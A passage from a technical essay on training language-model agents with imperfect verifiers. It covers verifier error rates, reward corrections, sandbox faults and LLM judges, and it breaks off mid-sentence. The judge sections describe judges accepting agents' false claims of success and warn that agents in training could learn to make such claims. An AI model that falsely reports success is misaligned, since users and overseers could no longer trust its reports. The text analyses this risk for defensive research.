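The direction of learning changes where the theory puts the boundary. With a J of 0.3 the model still improved, although the verifier rejected 70% of the correct programs in one setting and accepted 70% of the incorrect ones in the other. With a J just below 0 it lost nearly everything it could do. (Rad and colleagues suspect that part of this collapse came from answers that grew past the length limit and so received a zero.)

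The experiment is weaker evidence that errors leave the final result unchanged. When training stopped, every model trained on wrong verdicts was still behind the one trained on clean verdicts, so a developer with a fixed budget would have got a worse model. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would have ended.

Of the two settings with a J of 0.3, the one with only false passes did 1.4 points worse than the one with only false fails. Rad and colleagues link this difference to their analysis of late training, but that analysis predicts that incorrect runs die out faster when the verifier makes no false fails, which would favor the setting that did worse. The formula for the gap explains the difference better. If 12.8% of runs are correct, the gap is about 1.56 with false fails only and about 0.68 with false passes only, because false passes among the many incorrect runs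 add much more variance to the rewards. False passes therefore slow training more than false fails do while correct runs are rare, and less once correct runs are common.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, had earlier tested a harsher kind of error in mathematics. They flipped verdicts for whole questions, so that every correct answer to a flipped question earned 0 and every wrong answer earned 1. They argue that flipping single answers only makes rewards sparser and slows convergence. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 problems and tested it on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems. Its accuracy rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85% with clean verdicts and 72.02% with 40% of the questions flipped. With 50% flipped, training collapsed. Flip rates of 40% and 50% correspond to average J values of 0.2 and 0, so training collapsed where Rad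 and colleagues would expect it to.

When Lv and colleagues reversed 40% of the verdicts, the model lost less than four points. They also trained the same model with a reward that never checked an answer and instead gave 0.025 each time the model used one of 40 phrases such as "First I need to". The model reached 70.21%, before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space for an answer and its accuracy fell. The experiment is therefore a poor measure of how much correct verdicts matter, since a reward for stock phrases can do nearly as well. They conclude that the model had already learned most of the necessary mathematics and that training mainly brought it out.

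In the same setup, Llama-3.1-8B improved less even when every verdict was correct, and wrong verdicts hurt its training more. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), a paper on contaminated training data, also reports that gains from noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 models do not carry over to the Llama and OLMo families. An agent developer who cites the 40% figure is therefore relying on a result about one model family and a skill it already had.

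Lv and colleagues also tested the errors that reward models make on their own. They trained reward models of different accuracy to score answers to open-ended questions, then used each one to train Qwen-2.5-7B. In pairwise comparisons, the model trained with an 85%-accurate reward model had a net advantage of only 4% over the model trained with a 75%-accurate one. With 65% accuracy, the results were significantly worse. In mathematics, randomly flipping 40% of verdicts did little harm, even though only 60% were then correct. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a reward model's mistakes are unlikely to be random, which may be why it has to be more accurate.

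### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can try to undo them in the reward. Cai and colleagues propose two ways of doing this. The backward correction replaces each verdict $\tilde R$ with

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \text{false-pass rate}}{1 - \text{false-pass rate} - \text{false-fail rate}} .$$

The denominator is J. With the rates from before, the reward for a pass becomes $(1 - 0.1)/0.7 \approx 1.29$ and the reward for a fail becomes $(0 - 0.1)/0.7 \approx -0.14$. A correct run passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 = 1$. An incorrect run passes 10% of the time, so its average reward is $0.1 \times 1.29 - 0.9 \times 0.14 = 0$. These averages match the rewards a perfect verifier would have given.

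The corrected rewards are right only on average, and the gap between a pass and a fail grows as J shrinks. With a J of 0.2, the gap would be 5 instead of 1, which makes single updates erratic. The developer also has to know both error rates.

The forward correction needs only the false-fail rate. It gives each pass a weight equal to that rate and each fail a weight equal to the rate minus 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is then $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$ for correct runs and $0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = -0.7$ for incorrect runs. So on average, correct runs don't push the model in either direction, and incorrect runs push it away from repeating them. Since the probabilities of all possible runs add up to 1, making incorrect runs less likely makes correct ones more likely. The false-pass rate changes only the strength of the push.

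To estimate the false-fail rate during training, Cai and colleagues check every answer with a fixed rule, then use a small model judge called TinyV to recheck a random tenth of the fails. If the rule passes 400 of 1,000 answers and TinyV accepts 10 of the 60 fails it rechecks, then about 100 of the 600 failed answers were correct. That makes about 500 correct answers in total, so the estimated false-fail rate is $100/500 = 20\%$. The training software averages this estimate with earlier ones so that it doesn't jump from step to step. The method assumes that the rule never passes a wrong answer and that TinyV judges the rechecked answers correctly.

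Cai and colleagues counted a fixed rule's and a model judge's errors on 500 answers to MATH-500 problems. The rule rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. They report these counts as shares of all 500 answers, so the percentages can't go straight into the formula for J. Even so, the counts limit what the judge's J can be. If $c$ of the 500 answers were correct,

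$$J = 1 - \frac{81}{c} - \frac{168}{500 - c} ,$$

which is never higher than about 0.035, whatever the value of $c$. For these answers, the judge was hardly better than a coin. If half the answers were correct, the rule's J would be 0.79.

### Do the corrections do anything in GRPO?

Cai and colleagues report that when errors were injected at the rates above, models trained without correction performed much worse than models trained on clean verdicts, and that both corrections closed most of the gap. They tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks.

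For real errors, they trained with the fixed rule and compared several ways of dealing with its false fails. They report that appeals combined with the forward correction gave the strongest and most stable improvement. That advantage does not appear in the average results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B when the model has eight attempts at each problem:

| Reward used in training | Average score over six benchmarks (%) |
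|---|---|
| No training | 39.7 |
| Fixed rule | 42.6 |
| Model judge | 38.9 |
| Fixed rule with appeals | 41.5 |
| Fixed rule with appeals and forward correction | 42.4 |

Adding the correction to appeals gained 0.9 points, but the plain rule did just as well without the correction or appeals. Training on the model judge alone made the model slightly worse than it was before training, which is roughly what the theory predicts if the judge's J was near 0 here too.

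There is also a mathematical reason to doubt the corrections. Both only shift and stretch the rewards, and GRPO's normalisation removes any shift or stretch that is the same for the whole group. In a group of eight with four passes and four fails, the backward correction turns the rewards into 1.29 and −0.14, with a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The forward correction turns them into 0.2 and −0.8, with a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Either way, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as without a correction.

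One version of the paper's appendix describes this procedure, which normalises the corrected rewards as usual. Another version reports that both corrections measurably changed the advantages and gradients during training, which that procedure can't explain. The code may do something else, but until that is clear, the reported gains are weak evidence that the corrections work.

Under Cai and colleagues' assumptions, the direction of the update needs no correction. A run's average reward is its true reward multiplied by J, plus the false-pass rate. The added constant doesn't affect the average update, and multiplying by a positive J changes only the update's size. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion. The backward correction could still matter in a method that penalises drift and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because it would restore the weight of the reward relative to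 the penalty.

### Assumptions that fail for agents

All of these results assume that the verifier's error rates don't depend on what the model wrote, as Cai and colleagues state. They also show that when the rates do depend on it, the update gains an extra term, the covariance between the verifier's errors and the content of the runs. More training doesn't average this term out.

For agents, the assumption that errors are random often fails. The loose export test, for example, passes every file that drops customers, not a random tenth of the bad files. The experiments with random flips can't show what such errors do, so errors that follow a pattern, which Egashira and colleagues study, need separate evidence. So do wrong reference answers. *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (Bridgewater AIA Labs, 2026) disputes the claim that training is robust to them.

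Averaging J over many tasks can also hide the problem. A verifier that is always right on 85% of the tasks and always wrong on the other 15% has an average J of 0.7. But the formula applies to each task separately, so the verdicts on that 15% train the model toward the wrong behaviour. What the model learns on the other tasks may outweigh this, as seems to have happened in the mathematics experiment with flipped questions. That is less likely when the misjudged tasks have a requirement the others lack, such as the shop owner's requirement that no sale go missing.

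The theory also requires the agent to produce a correct run sometimes. If it never does, there is nothing to reinforce, and Rad and colleagues show that the share of incorrect runs then stays at 100%. Developers can leave out tasks that the agent never solves, but false passes make those tasks hard to recognise. With a false-pass rate of 10%, a task the agent cannot solve still gets a pass in about one run in ten, so it looks like a hard task that the agent sometimes solves.

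Finally, the experiments used single-turn tasks, in which the model writes one program or answer and the verifier checks it. The formula for the gap doesn't depend on the number of turns, since a run with 200 tool calls also gets one verdict, but the speed of training may well depend on it. In the fuller version of their model, Rad and colleagues find that incorrect runs disappear more slowly when they are spread over many different mistakes, and a long task offers far more ways to fail than a short program. Each agent run also takes more compute, so needing 1.4 times as many runs adds more compute for an agent than for a model that answers mathematics questions.

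In agent training, the wrong verdicts that best fit the theory come from random sandbox faults, such as a download that times out on one run and succeeds on the next. A developer can let training average out these errors, but repairing the sandbox may take fewer resources.

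## The case for repairing the sandbox first

Engineers who operate large training systems tend to check whether the infrastructure is causing wrong verdicts before they change the reward or the algorithm. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes how one team came to this view. During training of the previous version of the team's model, training sometimes crashed, and more often rewards rose very slowly. The team blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it and trying variants. It then audited a sample of early runs and found that roughly 16% contained at least one sandbox failure, which no change to the algorithm could have prevented.

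Sandbox faults are also the easiest errors to agree on. Whether a dash may stand in for a missing postcode depends on what the shop owner wants, so somebody has to ask her. But if the same patch passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday, one of the verdicts is wrong whatever she wants. The sandbox needs repair even when other remedies are used, because a model judge that reads the output of a crashed test, or a method that assigns credit to single steps, still works from a faulty record.

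### How sandbox faults change verdicts

Some faults come from memory limits. The software that runs containers has separate settings for the memory it reserves for a container and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) points out that if the two are equal, a momentary spike can end a run that would have succeeded. Tests can hit the limit too. Yan and colleagues graded the reference solutions to 2,401 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training. For 22 tasks from one data-processing library, the tests ran out of memory at 8 GiB and passed at 16 GiB.

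A timeout can cut off the agent or the tests. Amazon's grading software stopped tests after 300 seconds unless a job set its own limit. Some reference solutions failed only because of this default and passed with a limit of 1,800 seconds.

Before a sandbox can start, the machine needs the task's image, which for SWE-Gym can be several gigabytes. Yan and colleagues measured a median startup time of 17.4 seconds when the machine had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy. In a check of 280 tasks, nine received no verdict because the download counted toward the 120-second startup limit. In an earlier incident, an image had expired from the registry that stored it, so no sandbox could start.

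Unlike these faults, blocked network access is usually intentional. Amazon blocks outgoing traffic from its coding sandboxes because the agent's code runs with full administrator rights inside containers that share a machine with other jobs. If a test needs the internet, even a correct patch fails every time. Since the block has a purpose, the practical repair may be to drop the task.

Environment variables are named settings that programs read from the system, such as the time zone. In KAT-Coder's training, the code that started remote sandboxes overwrote some of these variables, which made some verifiers give wrong results. With the wrong time zone, for example, a test of the sales export could count a sale made just before midnight on the last day of the month in the next month and fail a correct patch.

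When a developer reuses a container to save time, leftover state causes errors. The usual Git commands restore the repository's files but leave installed packages, files elsewhere on the disk and background processes unchanged. Yan and colleagues graded 787 patches in reused containers and planted residue in some of them. With a plain Git reset, 64 verdicts were wrong, including all 60 that followed planted residue. None were wrong when the software compared the container with a record of its original state and repaired the differences.

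Some tests are flaky even in a clean container, and others never run. A test command can find no tests and still finish without an error, and a setup check that looks only at the command's exit code (the number a program returns to signal success or failure) will accept it. This fault can produce false passes, whereas most of the others produce false fails. Yan and colleagues also found that an early build of their tool service could report a failed command as successful. They could reproduce the bug at will, but their records don't show how often it occurred in training.

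### The KAT-Coder audit and repairs

KAT-Coder's developers traced most of their sandbox failures to nearly full disks and overwritten environment variables. Training needed so many large images at once that disks were about 95% full at peak times. The machines were almost constantly deleting old files to make room, and sandboxes became slow enough to time out. The developers changed the software to remove images early if it was unlikely to need them again, which brought disk use down to about 60%. They also fixed the environment variables.

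| Fault | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Runs lost to timeouts | 6–7% | below 1% |
| Runs with verdicts corrupted by wrong environment variables | 6–7% | below 1% |
| All sandbox errors | about 16% | below 2% |

According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, training collapses became about ten times rarer. This is a before-and-after comparison by the team that made the repairs, and the team made other changes between the two versions. It switched to PPO with finer credit for single steps, and it fixed a mismatch between the tokens the model had produced and the tokens used to train it. That mismatch had affected about 40% of samples on tasks of around 200 turns. The report doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

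The 16% is the share of runs with at least one fault, not the share with wrong rewards, because a run can contain a fault and still get the right verdict. The team describes only the 6–7% of runs with wrong environment variables as having flipped rewards. If those flips had been random and equally common in both directions, Youden's J would have been about 0.87. At that level, the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts slightly slower training rather than collapse.

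The faults may have done more damage than random flips would have. Disks filled up at peak load, so timeouts probably hit many runs at once. In the worst cases, a single fault left the agent with empty responses for about the next 40 steps. Training on such a run reinforces or discourages actions that the agent chose without seeing the results of its earlier actions.

### One patch under sixteen sets of conditions

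Amazon's figure of 15 unstable reference patches out of 500 comes from a controlled test. Yan and colleagues varied eight conditions: processor quota, number of processor cores, memory limit, network access, user account, shared memory, time zone and Python's hash seed. They graded every patch at least twice under each of 16 combinations of these conditions. The verdict was stable for 481 patches, depended on network access for 11 and depended on processor settings for 4. Of the other four, two failed consistently because of problems with their images and two had flaky tests.

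In the larger SWE-Gym collection, 115 of 2,401 tasks (4.8%) depended on the conditions. These shares of tasks can't be compared directly with KAT-Coder's share of runs. The harm also differs, because if a test always needs the network and the sandbox always blocks network access, every correct run fails. Usually the whole group then scores zero, which wastes compute but doesn't train the model toward wrong behavior. None of the 15 unstable tasks was in Amazon's production training, so the experiment shows how fragile the benchmark is but doesn't measure damage to a model.

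### When more memory changes the task

When runs fail because they reach the memory limit, a developer may want to raise it. Anthropic tested the effect of looser resource limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks that each come with recommended processor and memory amounts. It ran the same Claude model under six settings, from strict enforcement of those amounts to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 0.5% with no limit, and the score rose by 6 percentage points.

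Between the strict setting and three times the recommended resources, errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed only within the range of noise. Most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway, because the agent was not heading toward a correct solution when it hit the limit. Up to that level, the extra memory repairs the sandbox by removing crashes, without making the tasks noticeably easier.

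Removing the resource limit entirely, rather than setting it at three times the recommended level, cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than 2 points of the gain would be unexplained. Anthropic attributes the gain to approaches that work only with generous resources. One task, for example, is to fit a statistical model. Some language models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which exhausts the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. Removing the limit lets the first approach succeed, which makes the task easier.

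The right memory limit for training depends on user intent. If the shop owner's server has little memory, a repair that needs a large machine is no use to her, but a sandbox without limits would reward it. If her server has plenty of memory, a tight limit would penalize a good solution. The effect of memory limits on scores also varies between benchmarks. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

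Terminal-Bench's developers recalibrated version 4.0 with Anthropic's method, running the tasks with a lot of headroom and then choosing settings that did not affect the scores. They also gave every task an eight-hour time limit and fixed 19 tasks with flaky or misspecified parts. Their new version numbers make the same distinction between a repair and a change of task. People must rerun their agents after a change to the agent's resources, but they only need to regrade saved results after a change to the verifier.

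The eight-hour limit removes nearly all timeouts for the strongest models, but it also means the benchmark hardly tests speed. Claude Sonnet 5 still occasionally ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, so even a generous limit affects some agents more than others.

### What sandbox faults do to learning

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan trips with tools that search for flights, hotels and restaurants. During training, they gave each tool call a fixed chance, from 0 to 10%, of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. They tested the finished models without faults. Fault rates up to 5% hardly changed the success rate. At 10%, training was slower and less steady, and the final success rate was clearly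 lower.

These percentages are per call, so the share of affected runs is much higher. The model first learned the task from example runs that averaged 9.2 tool calls. At that length, a 5% fault rate affects about 38% of runs, and a 10% rate affects about 62%. So the model coped with faults in more than a third of its runs.

But these faults were mild, because the agent could see the error message and try again, and the verifier still judged the finished plan correctly. KAT-Coder's developers introduce errors such as missing packages, failed commands and truncated output into some of their training data, so that the model learns to continue after them. A fault in the grading sandbox has no such benefit, because the agent cannot see it or respond to it. The experiment by Wu and colleagues provides little evidence about how many grading faults training can tolerate.

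A reward for speed is far more sensitive to the sandbox than a pass/fail test. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write fast programs and ranked each program's running time against human solutions. They first measured the time on the machines that ran the training, where other work competed for the processor. When they reran unchanged programs, the rank moved by 41.2 percentage points on average. The original tests averaged 0.088 seconds, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second could decide the rank.

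The researchers could not find a reliable formula for converting the noisy timing measurements into clean ones, so they moved the timing to separate machines, wrote longer-running tests, and corrected for gradual changes in the machines' speed. Correcting for these changes raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh timings from 0.54 to 0.96, where 1 would mean identical order. With the full method, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote programs that were both correct and among the fastest 30% in 30.9% of attempts, compared with 13.7% after training on correctness alone. Better timing accounts for only part of that gain, which also depends on new reward designs and changes to GRPO.

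For ordinary pass/fail rewards, the most careful training comparison found no benefit from modifying the grading system. Yan and colleagues ran six pairs of training jobs with 150 steps each. One job in each pair used the original grading system. The other used a modified system that checked tasks before training, reused grading containers after checking their state, and required access tokens. On 112 new tasks, models trained with the modified system solved 46.1%, compared with 48.4% for those trained with the original, a difference of 2.33 points (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 4.22).

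The result doesn't show that the checks harmed learning. They removed three training tasks, so the two groups trained on different data. A tight limit on the number of containers also made about half the gradings wait. Yan and colleagues say they can't attribute the result to any single change. They later ran the current version of the system for 20 steps, and all 640 patches could be applied and graded, but that test had no comparison group. The main evidence that repairs improve learning is therefore KAT-Coder's before-and-after account.

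### Separating sandbox noise from the agent's randomness

Two runs of the same task can get different verdicts even in a perfect sandbox, because a language model's output is partly random. GRPO depends on this variation. Sandbox noise is the variation in verdicts that remains when the same patch is tested repeatedly.

Grading each patch several times separates the two. If $\pi$ is the probability that a given patch passes, the total variance of the verdicts is

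$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{verdict}) = \mathbb{E}[\pi(1-\pi)] + \operatorname{Var}(\pi).$$

The first term is sandbox noise, and the second comes from differences between the agent's patches. Suppose half of the export patches are correct, a correct patch passes 90% of its gradings, and an incorrect one never passes. The first term is $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.045$, and the second is $0.2025$. Sandbox noise then accounts for about 18% of the variance in the rewards.

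In a well-maintained system, the share can be much smaller. During another Amazon training comparison, Yan and colleagues graded patches a second time in a fresh container. The second verdict matched the first in all 2,103 cases where the first container was also fresh, and in 3,642 of the 3,646 cases where it had been reused. Three of the four disagreements involved the same faulty container.

Repeated grading, however, misses two kinds of error. If the sandbox always blocks a network connection that the tests need, both gradings give the same wrong verdict. And if a fault occurs while the agent is working, it changes the patch itself. Yan and colleagues reproduced such a fault in a file-editing tool that read only the first 2,000 lines of a file. The tool deleted 655,315 lines across 408 test edits. A grader would correctly fail the damaged files, but the failure would count against the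 agent even though the tool caused it.

### Remedies from task check to discarded run

The repairs that take the fewest resources happen before training. Yan and colleagues apply each task's reference solution and an empty patch under the training job's conditions. The reference must pass twice and the empty patch must fail twice. This check takes 0.06 to 0.14 container-hours per task, and it rejected two SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests accepted an empty patch. In earlier training jobs that included both tasks, roughly a fifth of the passes on those tasks were false, but these false passes made up less than 0.4% of all verdicts.

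KAT-Coder's developers check the sandbox while building it. In their system, AutoBuilder, one agent writes a script that installs a repository's software and runs its tests. A second agent executes the script in a clean sandbox and reads the test framework's detailed report instead of the exit code. It accepts the sandbox only if more than 90% of the expected tests ran and the results were the same each time. Otherwise it returns the errors to the first agent for another attempt. With templates and a library of earlier solutions, the success rate rose from 16.5% to 57.2%, and the system produced over 100,000 sandboxes in 12 programming languages. (The 90% threshold still allows up to a tenth of the tests to go missing, possibly including the one that matters.)

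A reference check also skips the step in which the software extracts the agent's patch. In Amazon's 20-step run, the images for six tasks already contained edits that prevented the extracted patches from applying. The grader had to undo those edits in 165 of the 168 runs on these tasks. Of the 168 runs, 72 passed, and at least 69 of those would have scored zero if the grader had not undone the edits, even though a stored reference solution might have passed the check.

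During training, the safest way to avoid leftover state is to grade every patch in a fresh container. Amazon found that waiting for these containers took 4.5–6.8% of training time. Keeping containers ready in advance reduced the wait to 1–2%, but the sandboxes then reserved about two and a half times as much processor time.

If a recognised infrastructure fault interrupts grading, the software can grade the same patch again. It should not retry ordinary test failures, because retries give a bad patch more chances to pass a flaky test. If a bad patch passes one time in ten, accepting the first pass in three attempts raises its false-pass rate to 27%. Retrying the agent's own commands is also risky, because a command that timed out may already have made some of its changes. Sandman therefore sends each command only once.

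When retries produce no verdict, Amazon's training software resamples by starting a new run at the same task. This takes more compute and can leave the group with fewer long runs than the agent would normally produce. If each turn has a 0.1% chance of a fatal fault, about 2% of 20-turn runs will need replacement, compared with 18% of 200-turn runs.

The last option is to discard the run without replacing it. *ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this after explicit sandbox failures, such as a connection error or a sandbox that does not start, and leaves the run out of both the group's average and the update. Suppose four of eight runs pass, two fail and two crash. If crashes count as fails, the passes get advantages of $+1$, and the fails and crashes get $-1$. If the developer discards the crashes, the passes get about $+0.71$, the real fails get about $-1.41$, and the update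 does not discourage anything the agent did in the crashed runs.

### Crashes that the agent caused

A weakness of discarding crashed runs is that an agent isn't penalized for crashing its own sandbox. It might do this by loading a huge file into memory, filling the disk or starting processes that never end.

Discarding crashed runs removes the penalty for crashing and can also make training favour a less reliable method. Suppose the agent can repair the sales export in two ways. Loading the whole sales history into memory crashes the sandbox in 50% of runs, passes in 40% and fails in 10%. Reading the history line by line never crashes and passes in 60%. If crashes count as fails, training favours reading line by line, because it passes in 60% of runs rather than 40%. If the developer discards crashed runs, loading the whole history passes in 80% of the runs that remain, so training favours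 it, although it would give the owner a working export less often.

Anthropic's finding that most crashed tasks would have failed anyway supports the objection, at least for runs killed for exceeding strict memory limits. Zero was usually the right score for those runs, so discarding them would throw away correct information. The same finding somewhat weakens the case for repair, because preventing such a crash often wouldn't change the score.

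Song and colleagues avoid part of the problem by limiting which failures they excuse. They stop runs that exceed the time limit, but their rule for explicit sandbox failures doesn't cover those runs. However, they also discard runs whose record splits into too many branches, which usually means the model got stuck in repeated or failed attempts. One of the programs they train with prompts the model for a new response after a malformed tool call, so a model that keeps writing malformed calls could have its run discarded instead of penalized. Their training remained stable for 200 to 400 steps, but they used several other safeguards, so this result doesn't test the discarding rule.

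As a compromise for runs that grow too long, Wu and colleagues keep the run's reward in the group's average but do not train on the run itself. Applied to the group with two crashes, this would give the passes $+1$ and the real fails $-1$, without directly encouraging or discouraging the crashed runs. It would also reduce the advantage of the crash-prone export method, because its crashes would still lower the average.

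If the sandbox fails before the agent's first action, the agent can't be responsible, and the developer can safely discard the run. The cause of a later failure is harder to determine. Yan and colleagues found that a command with endless output could exhaust the sandbox's memory and kill the service that connects it to the agent, which could look like a lost connection from outside. They changed the service to discard the excess output, so the command now ends in a normal timeout and the run can continue to grading. The developer no longer has to decide whether to discard the run.

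## The case for letting a language model judge the result

Even a perfectly reliable sandbox can only run the test that a developer wrote. For the sales export, the developer could let the test accept a dash as well as an empty cell for a missing postcode, but the next patch may write "n/a". A language model can recognise that all three mean the same thing without a rule for each. It can also consider requirements that the test leaves out. Given the owner's request and the exported file, it might work out that a sales report should contain every sale.

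Rule-based checkers reject some correct answers even in mathematics, where they ought to work best. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used ones. More than 99% of the answers they passed were correct, but they rejected about 14% of the correct answers. They can fail to match equivalent answers in different units, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". They also rejected more correct answers when a stronger model wrote them. On a general science dataset, one checker rejected 53% of the correct answers.

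### Rechecking only what the rule rejected

A developer can add a judge without giving up the rule. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to review only the answers that a rule rejects. (Cai and colleagues used this model to estimate a rule's false-fail rate.) It works like this:

1. The rule compares the model's answer with the reference answer. If they match, the reward is 1 and the judge plays no part.
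2. If they don't match, TinyV receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer.
3. TinyV outputs "True" or "False", and "True" changes the reward from 0 to 1.

TinyV rechecks only the answers that the rule rejects, which adds about 6% to the resources needed for training. It can therefore remove false fails and add false passes, but not the reverse. If a rule rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers it rechecks and 5% of the wrong ones, the false-fail rate falls to 2%, the false-pass rate rises to 5%, and Youden's J improves from 0.80 to 0.93.

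The abstract of *TinyV* gives the size of the problem as "over 38% of model-generated responses", the figure that Cai and colleagues cite, but this is a share of only the responses that the rule rejected. Xu and colleagues had a model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, for about a million responses in all. They kept the 226,000 that were in the right format but failed the rule, and asked two larger language models to recheck them. Both models accepted 87,000, or 38.5%. The researchers reviewed 200 of these by hand and disagreed with one. The 87,000 are less than 9% of all responses. Xu and colleagues don't report how many responses were correct, but at most about 774,000 can have passed the rule, so the false-fail rate was roughly 10% or more.

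Even that rate can waste a lot of training, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every run fails. In an early phase of one training run on hard questions, the rule found no correct answer for 50% of the questions, compared with 35% for the larger models.

The gain from TinyV depends heavily on the test. On HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard for rules to check, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.68% when trained with TinyV and 58.64% when trained with the rule alone. On the other three benchmarks, its averages were almost the same, at 49.72% and 49.54%. A second model, specialised in mathematics, gained 1.6 points on those three. Xu and colleagues chose training questions on which the rule was known to produce false fails, so a developer with ordinary questions should expect a smaller gain. When Cai and colleagues added an appeals step to their own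 fixed rule, the average score fell slightly.

Huang and colleagues had better results with a similar design. They had an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model recheck answers the rule had rejected. This raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% and made training take 25.7% longer. Training longer with the rule alone did not close the gap, which is evidence against waiting for false fails to average out. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) adds that a strong model judge matters most when the training answers are hard to verify.

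### Reading a whole run

Many agent tasks have no single reference answer, so the judge has to work from the record of what the agent did. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, describe a simple design for web agents:

1. The software collects the user's goal, the agent's actions and written reasoning, and the final web page, either as a screenshot or as a text outline of its elements.
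2. A language model reads this record and answers three questions: whether the agent reached the goal, whether it took needless actions that could have side effects, and whether it went round in circles.
3. The software turns the answer about the goal into a pass or a fail.

To test such judges, Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 runs from five benchmarks and compared the labels with the verdicts of 12 judges and of the benchmarks' own scripts. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the script marked the answer wrong because it accepted only the bare name.

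Across all benchmarks, the scripts passed 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, passed 83.1% of them. However, 30.2% of the judge's passes were wrong, compared with 16.2% of the scripts' passes. Lù and colleagues conclude that judges need to become more precise before they are useful for training.

According to the theory of Rad and colleagues, the judge would be the better source of rewards, even though more of its passes are wrong. If 30% of all runs succeeded, which is near the average in the groups of runs for which Lù and colleagues give a success rate, these figures imply a J of about 0.51 for the scripts and 0.68 for the judge. The judge has the higher J as long as no more than about half of the runs succeed.

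But that theory assumes random errors, and the judge tended to err by believing the agent. In one run, the agent opened the wrong product page and wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Because claiming success is much easier than completing a task, an agent in training could learn to make false claims.

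The judges were also poor at identifying harm outside the request. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported a side effect, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. A model judge can weigh requirements that no rule encodes, but these judges did not do so reliably.

### Agreement bias and a two-step remedy

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call this tendency to approve flawed runs agreement bias. They tested judges that can read images on about 1,300 runs by web and desktop agents. They used the benchmarks' scripts as the standard of correctness, after fixing obvious bugs in some of them. The judges often wrote a chain of reasoning arguing that a failed run had succeeded.

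The usual ways of getting better answers from a language model did little to improve the judge. On the web tasks, a judge that reasoned before its verdict caught 47% of the failed runs. Taking the majority of several verdicts raised the rate to 48%, since voting can't correct an error that most of the verdicts share. Offering only "success" and "failure" as labels, without "partial success", lowered it to 36%.

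Their remedy is self-grounded verification. The judge first receives only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a good run should involve. It then receives the full run along with that description, and gives a verdict. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the description works as an impartial reference because the judge writes it before receiving the run. The table shows the effect on three of the 14 judges.

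| Judge | Failed runs caught, one step (%) | Failed runs caught, two steps (%) | Successful runs passed, one step (%) | Successful runs passed, two steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 65 | 96 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 76 | 94 | 88 |
| GPT-5 | 78 | 87 | 86 | 85 |

GPT-4.1 Mini improved the most, by 25 points on failed runs and 14 points in overall accuracy. GPT-5 was less biased to begin with, so the bias may shrink as judges improve. However, Andrade and colleagues found that it grows when the agent is strong relative to the judge.

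The two-step judges pass slightly fewer successful runs, but failing some of those runs may be better for training. In one task, the user asks for the cheapest product of a certain kind, and the agent searches for the product and buys the first result. The script passes the run, presumably because that result happened to be the right item. The two-step judge fails it because the agent never checked whether anything else was cheaper. If the item was the cheapest, the user got what she wanted and the judge's verdict is a false fail. But that verdict is closer to her request and may be the better reward, because training on the script's pass would reinforce buying whatever comes first.

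Andrade and colleagues also used the judge to give a web agent feedback while it worked. The agent completed 45% of tasks alone, 46% with an ordinary judge and 54% with the two-step judge. They did not update the agent's weights, so the agent could not learn the judge's weak points.

A developer who tests a judge only on good runs will miss agreement bias. *ParaAgent* (2026) reports that the judge it used as a training reward agreed with human labels on 81% to 89% of verdicts, depending on the criterion, and concludes that the judge is reliable. But the sample was 100 "gold" runs, presumably mostly good, so the agreement rates are weak evidence of how often the judge would pass a bad run.

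### Scoring a written rubric item by item

Another way to keep a judge from approving a run on its general impression is to give it a rubric, a list of separate requirements with weights. For the sales export, a rubric might give 5 points if the file contains every sale, 3 if the export finishes when a postcode is missing, and 2 if the agent explains its change. The judge decides on each item separately, and the reward is

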